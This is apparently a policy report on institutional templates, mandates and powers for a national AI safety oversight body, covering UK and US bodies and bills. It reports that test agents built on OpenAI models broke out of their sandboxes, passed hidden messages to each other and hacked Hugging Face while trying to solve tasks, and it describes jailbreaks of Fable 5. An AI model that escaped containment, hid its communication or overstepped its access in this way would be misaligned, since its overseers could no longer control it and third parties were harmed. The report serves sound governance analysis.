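# Institutional templates for a national AI safety oversight body

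## What an AI safety oversight body does and how to compare templates

An AI safety oversight body is a national institution that checks the safety of the most capable AI systems. Some can give orders to the companies that build these systems, while others can only test, study and advise. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute, the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, and the European Union's AI Office in the European Commission. Governments that want a stronger body usually take an existing institution, such as a drug regulator or a bank supervisor, as a template and ask how much of its structure would carry over.

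A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The term has no fixed technical meaning because the frontier moves, so legislators have to choose a measurable proxy. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act uses dollar thresholds instead. Computing for training must cost over $100 million, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revenue rule appears to miss new models in their first months on sale.

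Two events in 2026 explain much of the demand for public oversight. In April, the developer Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it could break into computer systems. Senator Mark Warner then told a Senate committee that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model had got into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who recounted this in the magazine Persuasion, noted that experts later qualified the claim. In July, OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The developer usually knows the most about a dangerous model, but it also earns money by releasing it. Fukuyama concluded that the United States currently depends on the good intentions of a few chief executives.

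### Six jobs

"Oversight" covers six quite different jobs, and a body may do one of them or all six.

An oversight body may test models by having its staff run them and, for example, ask for help with an attack to see whether the safeguards hold. It may also set standards by deciding how to measure a danger and how much of it is acceptable. Much of this work is still undone, and companies write the standards where no public body does. In June 2026 there was no agreed way to grade the severity of a jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

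A body may also inspect companies, including their security, their records, and what they do with models before anyone outside can use them. Testing cannot replace inspection. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach, so a body that examined only models being prepared for release would have missed it. A body may also have the power to permit or stop a release, either by requiring the developer to get a licence beforehand or by ordering a halt. After something has gone wrong, it may investigate the accident. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of US House members plans to do similar work. Their new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus will assess the causes of AI incidents with help from members' contacts in industry and intelligence. Finally, a body may advise government, a job that requires access and judgement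 but no power over anyone.

Some of these jobs conflict. Companies that voluntarily let a body test their models may become less forthcoming once the same body can block a release. A body that approved a model is also poorly placed to investigate a later accident involving it, because its own decision is part of what went wrong. A designer therefore has to decide which jobs the body will do before choosing an institution to copy.

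### Four tests

Every template in the chapters that follow faces the same four tests.

Staffing refers to whether the body can hire and keep people who understand what they are checking. Fukuyama rates the US government's AI capacity as badly deficient, and frontier developers compete for the few people with this expertise.

An oversight body's mandate sets out which companies and risks it covers and what powers it has, as defined by law or its founding document. The body can't act outside that mandate, so the wording of a definition can exclude a serious incident. For example, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and it defines an incident as something that happens outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased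 model, so the bill as worded does not appear to cover it.

Independence is freedom from direction by ministers or the regulated companies. People would not trust a football referee paid by the home club, even if the decisions were fair. Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can impose consequences, such as a legislature, a court, an auditor or the public. For example, a planning officer who refuses a house extension must give written reasons, and the owner can appeal.

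An institution can be independent without being less accountable. No minister may tell a judge how to decide a case, for example, but the judge gives reasons in public and a higher court can overturn the decision.

Independence should be divided further into legal and practical independence, since a body can have either or both. A statute can provide legal independence by giving the head of the body a fixed term and forbidding ministers to intervene in individual cases. A body is independent in practice if it sometimes decides against the wishes of powerful people. Even a regulator with an excellent statute may hold back when its budget is up for renewal. A unit inside a ministry may work without interference for years despite having no legal protection, but a minister who objects to its work can still step in.

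Independence from ministers is also different from independence from industry. A private regulator funded by its members' fees may be largely free of government control but very close to the companies. A ministerial unit is close to the government and further from the companies, though they can still influence it through the minister. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) mentions a private call in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

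A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of the industry it regulates. Even without bribes, a regulator that relies on companies for its information, its experts and its staff's next jobs can come to see matters their way. Fukuyama warns that a government invites this when it outsources its technical capacity to private firms. Capture is hard to establish from outside. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. Lau and colleagues add that Commerce insists it followed proper procedure. Passing a case to prosecutors can be ordinary, so the facts are consistent with either capture or normal practice. Published reasons for the decision would help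 outsiders tell which it was, which is one way accountability protects a regulator's independence.

### Choosing a template by the problem it was built for

A regulator can be a poor template even if it was built for a similar problem. Templates are usually justified by such similarities. For example, the argument for modelling an AI regulator on a medicines regulator is that medicines are also risky products that their makers understand better than the state does. But when road haulage grew in the early twentieth century, the US Congress assigned it to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which existed to regulate railways. Fukuyama considers this a mistake because the economics of lorries are nothing like those of trains, and he suspects that AI too will need a specialised regulator.

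Most comparisons of this kind rest on a researcher's hunch about which industry AI resembles. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to do better. Working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, they searched all US federal agencies for which they could find data and scored them on traits that seemed to matter for advanced AI:

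- intensity, the number of binding words such as "shall" and "must" in the agency's regulations;
- expertise, the share of employees with a doctorate;
- enforcement, a composite of the number and size of the agency's fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 share index;
- risk assessment, the frequency of terms such as "risk analysis" in its regulations;
- uncertainty assessment, the frequency of terms such as "sensitivity analysis" or "fault tree".

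They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, averaged the results for each agency, and flagged the top 5% for a closer look. After they removed agencies that do not really regulate, 16 remained. The Environmental Protection Agency had the highest aggregate score, at 1, followed by the Federal Reserve at 0.54. The average was 0.03. Financial regulators filled most of the next places. The table shows the percentile ranks of the Environmental Protection Agency and of five agencies from the fields that AI proposals most often borrow from.

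| Agency | Intensity | Expertise | Enforcement | Risk assessment | Uncertainty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Federal Reserve | 93 | 99 | 86 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 96 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 98 | no data | 90 | 95 | 0 | 97 |
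| Federal Aviation Administration | 98 | no data | 78 | 94 | 98 | 96 |

Few people propose a pollution regulator as a model for AI, so the environmental result is surprising and useful. Experts the team interviewed pointed out that many of the agency's rules, such as those on possible carcinogens, deal with risks that are rare or poorly understood.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the ranking as a list of cases to study, explicitly not as an endorsement, and its measures are crude. The tax service, for example, comes second on intensity. Counting words in regulations does not show what an agency does from day to day, an objection raised by three of the five interviewees. The enforcement score includes only fines, but the Food and Drug Administration mostly works by making companies suspend sales, the power closest to stopping the release of a model.

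The worst gap is in measuring catastrophic risk. The team had planned a sixth measure for low-probability, high-consequence risks, which frontier AI bills are mostly about, but dropped it after specialists disagreed about which terms would capture it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their answers scored slightly below 0, compared with 0.86 for risk assessment.

The design of the search has two further limits. It covers only federal agencies, so it excludes private regulators, foreign regulators and international laboratories. It also does not measure accountability, and its only evidence on independence is whatever the fines suggest. A high score shows that an agency has many rules and many experts, but not whether it did its work well.

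### The position in early December 2026

The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has no law that broadly regulates AI, but it took a model off the market in June. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme that let developers offer a new frontier model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from both, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the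 government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note in the National Law Review, described the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted it. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and trained a new filter that it claims stops the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, although it reports that CAISI also examined the safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

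After talks, the US lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set terms under which Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

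The June action was quick, and a statutory body would struggle to act within three days of a release. But accountability was poor, with no public statement of reasons, no hearing, and a settlement that took the form of a letter. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. Anthropic, which is not a neutral party, accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a statutory process for it.

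On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal role, which would put the deadline at the start of February 2027. Of the six jobs, it does the advisory one and some coordination. Trump says its aim is to keep America's lead, and it has no independence from him.

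Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with more duties for larger developers. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A cabinet member would still hold the power, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) shows how much the process would differ from June's. The developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, courts in Washington could review it, and Congress would receive every order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier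 model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, but it is less clear whether that would rule out another export-control directive on ordinary national-security grounds.

That version is out of date. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July text would have barred states from adding new duties in the same areas. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte and that her rewrite would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. She had not released a full text by 29 November.

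The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Warner wants the national standards institute to lead model testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

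Bills that have not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will hold both chambers, but Trump can still veto bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found interest in AI legislation in both parties, but the law firm would not predict the scope or timing of any law under divided government.

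## Setting the mandate and powers

Whoever drafts the founding law must decide which developers to cover, at what stage of a model's life to oversee it, whether the body can stop a model or only advise, and which jobs to give to a different institution.

### Whom to cover

Most American drafts begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or 9.9 × 10^25, just under the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. The great merit of the rule is that a company knows before it starts training whether the law will apply, but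 the company can also plan a model that falls just under the threshold.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would start with a training threshold of 10^26 operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceed. He concedes that the threshold measures the scale of training and indicates little about what a model can do. It also leaves out everything that happens after training, including reasoning effort, the computation a model uses while working on a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. The agents also pooled their work across separate runs.

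A capability test instead checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. It measures what people worry about, but a model has to be tested to find out whether the law covers it, so the body would need access to models that may turn out to be outside its mandate. Thomas would use the compute threshold for now and let the supervising agency replace it once tests improve. The agency could also designate individual companies that had plainly organized themselves to stay below the threshold. He would not let the industry draw the boundary, because established developers would draw it to suit themselves. Fukuyama warns in Persuasion that technical change will overtake detailed rules in a statute almost immediately, which is another reason to let an agency update the threshold.

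Company size is the other common test. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. This exempts small firms from the paperwork, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no products on sale. Anthropic's proposed framework for a federal law closes part of that gap by covering makers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would still exclude a small firm with a dangerous specialised model, such as one trained on biological data.

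Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only a framework, would set requirements according to a company's value. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which companies would need a charter.

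All these tests work badly for foreign developers and for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The European Union has rules for open models, but Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that regulators cannot verify what providers declare and that offshore developers can ignore the rules without serious consequences. Thomas would put the duty on domestic companies that host or deploy the model. A cloud provider could not offer a closed foreign model without a certificate. For open models, the supervising agency would keep a register of cleared versions, tested at public expense, and a deployer would have to declare under penalty that it had not weakened the safeguards.

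Thomas admits that determined individuals would still get the models, but he expects to reach businesses, which account for most of the use. That seems reasonable for ordinary commercial risks but much less so for terrorism, where one user is enough to cause harm. A halt order also does little once people have downloaded a model, so the body has to examine domestic developers' open-weight models before release.

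### Which stage to cover

The Hugging Face attack is a useful case for deciding how early in a model's life a mandate should begin. In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents built on them worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to block access to the internet and, in most cases, contact between agents. The agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems in late May.

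On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to the message board and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the store and testing resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board.

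The ExploitGym evaluation measured hacking ability, so OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, starting on 11 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

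The table compares six mandates with these events. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| Law or proposal | Stage covered | Would it have reached the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Before first release and after major changes | Not for the main model |
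| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Systems on offer to third parties | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act (law) | On the market or in service | Doubtful |
| SB 53 (California law) | Internal use and release | Right stage, but too little harm |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Development, internal use and release | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Thomas's proposed regulator | The whole life of a model | Yes, through audits |

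The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that release inside a company also counts, so the Act would cover a model that a developer's own staff use. Internal use can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. But an evaluation of an unreleased prototype looks like testing that the exemption covers. The EU's AI Office also gained its powers to demand documents, evaluations and model access only on 2 August, as The Next Web reported, after the attack was over.

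SB 53's failure is more instructive, because the law covers internal use and describes the right conduct but sets a high threshold for reporting. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control among the risks the law covers. But a risk is catastrophic under the law only if it would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Deception by a model is a reportable incident only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", in the wording that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier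 AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes. The state concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, now says Governor Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

A lower reporting threshold could have made a difference. SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the law had counted a test model's unauthorised internet access as an incident, OpenAI's report would have been due around mid-June, about a month before the break-in. The oversight body would then have needed someone who could see why the report mattered, possibly among many dull ones. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of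 agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which is specific to AI. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, a little public information and redacted letters (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has settled who is right, but four months after the attack the state was still arguing about access to the facts. An oversight body with a right to inspect could seek those facts without suing first.

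There are good arguments against extending the body's powers to development. Developers run experiments constantly, and requiring a licence for each one would slow all their work, including safety research. Companies also learn what their models can do by testing them without safeguards, so banning such tests would leave both companies and the state knowing less. A better rule would let developers run these tests without prior approval, but set conditions for isolation and monitoring, list the signs that require staff to stop, and let inspectors check compliance. The law would then cover training, testing and internal deployment, but require permission at most for internal deployment.

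### Advising, stopping and the burden of proof

An advisory body is easier to set up, gets more candour from companies, and can raise suspicions without having to prove them in court. President Trump's order of 2 June takes this approach and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, while OpenAI has proposed a federal evaluator without a veto. The weakness of an advisory body is that it could not have stopped OpenAI's staff on 27 June, when they let the evaluation run despite seeing an alarm.

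If the body can stop a model, the law must specify who has to prove what. The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be for a new model.

Anthropic's draft bill puts a heavy burden on the government. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model carries a foreseeable risk of causing, in the near term, over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done damage on that scale. The test concerns future harm, so Commerce could still argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also break into a hospital network. But the judge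 would have to accept a forecast, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act also makes the government justify itself, but only at a hearing after the Secretary has issued the order. This matters a great deal when events move fast. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had wide access to its systems by the next day, which would have left a judge little time to rule on an application. Until the dispute is settled, Anthropic's draft leaves the public exposed to the risk, while the FRONTIER Act puts the burden of the order on the developer.

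Jayapal's framework would shift the burden of proof to developers of high-risk systems, who would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities and obtain approval before release. Developers are well placed to produce this evidence because they have the data and the money. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, argues that a regulator should be able to delay a system when evidence is incomplete. But nobody can now prove a general-purpose model safe, because people may ask it to do an unlimited range of things, so a strict reading of the rule would block every release. The rule would work only if the law or the regulator specified what developers have to show, for example that skilled testers tried for a fixed number of days to get help with a weapon and failed.

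A draft Senate bill from September combines the power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and courts normally judge whether it was met after the harm has happened. It encourages caution where no inspector is looking, but it cannot replace the power to stop an activity already under way.

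Any system of review before release also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses its deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend the period by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish in time. This prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. It also means that an overworked reviewer approves models by default, most likely when a model is hard to test or several arrive together. Congress could severely weaken the law just by cutting the reviewer's budget. For comparison, the EU unit that enforces the AI Act's rules on frontier models had 36 people when its powers began.

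If an agency's failure to decide counts as refusal, the agency has little reason to hurry. It takes the blame for a harmful release, while others bear most of the harm from a late one. American drug reviews have target dates, but a missed date does not approve the drug. For AI, the review period could pause while the developer owes information, and the agency's head could extend it once by giving the legislature written reasons. If the extension also ended without a decision, the developer could release the model to vetted users only. This is practicable, since Anthropic and OpenAI both limited models in this way in 2026.

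The case for giving the body some power to issue stop orders looks strong after July, but different orders will need different standards of proof. A pause of a few days for an inspection should require only reasonable suspicion. A ban lasting months can destroy a company's product, so it should require evidence that would survive in court.

### Which jobs to keep apart

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting a civilian nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. The same five commissioners answered for both, so a strict safety ruling counted against their success as promoters. By the early 1970s the conflict had badly damaged the commission's credibility. Long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses water, revealed that some of the AEC's experts doubted its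 rules.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Licensing and inspection went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Research, promotion and weapons work went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was only one motive. After the 1973 oil embargo, the Nixon administration also hoped that a specialised agency would license reactors faster.

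The split removed the formal conflict. The NRC did not have to promote the nuclear industry, and in March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. But the AEC's regulatory staff had moved to the new agency and kept their habits. The accident at Three Mile Island happened about two weeks after the shutdown order. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated.

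Commercial pressure also continued to influence the regulator. In 2001 NRC staff let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run several weeks past the date by which they had wanted it shut for inspection. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that staff had made the decision largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The government's weapons plants remained outside the NRC's remit, and the Department of Energy both ran them and supervised their safety. Congress added an outside safety board in 1988, but it can only make recommendations. An AI law that exempts models built for the military would leave the same gap in independent oversight.

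Several AI safety bodies sit in departments that promote the AI industry. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI to the Commerce Department, which Thomas describes as leaning towards industry. This conflict of interest is tolerable while the bodies only test and advise, since the worst a minister can do is ignore or bury a finding. It becomes serious once the department can halt a model, as Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act. Commerce already has to weigh sales against security when it licenses chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that by May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and that the administration had opened the way to some of these sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive.

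Thomas would still keep the new supervising agency in Commerce. He argues that presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency, wherever it sits, will follow the party in power. He would separate CAISI's model evaluations from its work on standards, which would stay with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The AEC's history suggests that this is the wrong way to divide the work. The AEC's trouble came from having the same people responsible for the industry's growth and its safety, and under Thomas's plan the Commerce Secretary would still be responsible for both. He is right that a separate agency would not escape the president's control, but at least nobody would judge its head by the industry's sales.

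Moving reviews to the NSA would avoid the commercial conflict of interest but create another. The agency gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computer systems, so it may want to use the abilities it is supposed to judge. It could be excellent at testing models' hacking skills, but another body should decide whether a model is released.

The wording of a mandate can also create a duty to promote the industry. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Under Google's proposal for an industry-funded AI regulator, the body would balance safety with innovation and "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe objects that caution then starts to look like a threat to national competitiveness. A legislature may reasonably want speed, and it can get some by setting deadlines and funding the body adequately.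 It should leave promotion of the industry to another department, which can argue its case in public when the safety body proposes to stop a model.

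## Technical institutes and offices inside government departments

A government can set up an oversight body quickly by putting it inside an existing department, because a minister can usually do this without a new law. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes this way in November 2023. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* groups them with Japan's because all three were technical bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Technical institutes like these test and study models but cannot give orders to companies. The EU's AI Office also sits inside an executive, the European Commission, but it is backed by legislation and can fine developers.

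### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for a minister. It has no legal right to access any developer's models. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, normally before release. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) mentions agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

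The exchange lets the government learn early what a model can do and gives the developer a second set of specialists looking for faults. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these specialists have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The 2025–26 annual report of the parent department, DSIT, puts the number of advanced models tested at more than 30.

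Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Its annual budget is about $80 million, judging by an Associated Press comparison with its American counterpart. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, well over a year's spending at that rate. The institute's leadership has been less steady. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* as director a few months after joining, and by November 2026 the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

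The institute's most discussed work of 2026 was its April evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos, which showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary at the time, said afterwards that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute. The institute also measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. Two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the newer gap holds, a government that persuades a developer to restrict a dangerous closed model gains perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

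On 30 November the institute published a letter from its directors to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. It did so because he asked, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This is typical of accountability in a ministerial unit. Ministers answer to Parliament for what the institute does, but they can also influence how much Parliament sees.

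Ministers control the mandate too. At its launch in 2023 the institute was supposed to study everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced in a speech in Munich that "Safety" in its name would become "Security". DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech and would gain a team on criminal misuse. Kyle insisted that its work would not change. Narrowing the focus took only a minister's decision, though it may well have been sensible for a small body.

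The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a new biosecurity programme in the 2026 Budget came with up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding to please either company, but its ministers want the companies' goodwill for other reasons, and its staff need that goodwill to get access to the next model.

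#### Seventeen days without access

In late September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access was restored after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

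The White House intervened although Britain had not fallen out with the developers, and the institute had no legal claim to set against the White House's request. Narayan acknowledged this in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Without a statute, the institute cannot demand a model, a document or an explanation, or delay a release. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. If that law had been in force in September, the developers would have had to weigh a British legal duty against an American request that was not a law. Some might still have followed the American request and launched late in Britain, or not at all, so a statute would strengthen the institute's position without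 guaranteeing access.

#### Whether to legislate

Soon after the Labour government took office in July 2024, Kyle told technology companies that a coming AI bill would cover the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The bill would also make the institute an "arm's length" body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, according to *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025). More than two years later, the institute is still a directorate.

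The government's current position is that it will "legislate wherever necessary", as Narayan put it in October. The nearest thing to a concrete plan is a set of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and subsequent reviews.

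In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, criticised the plans for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as the operators of essential services. That would be a poor choice, because victims may not know what caused an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents, so an early report from Hugging Face would probably have left out the agents' involvement, the most important fact.

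Burnham used stronger language on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed international guardrails that include checks on developers by independent experts. In the UK, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but he did not propose to compel them to do either.

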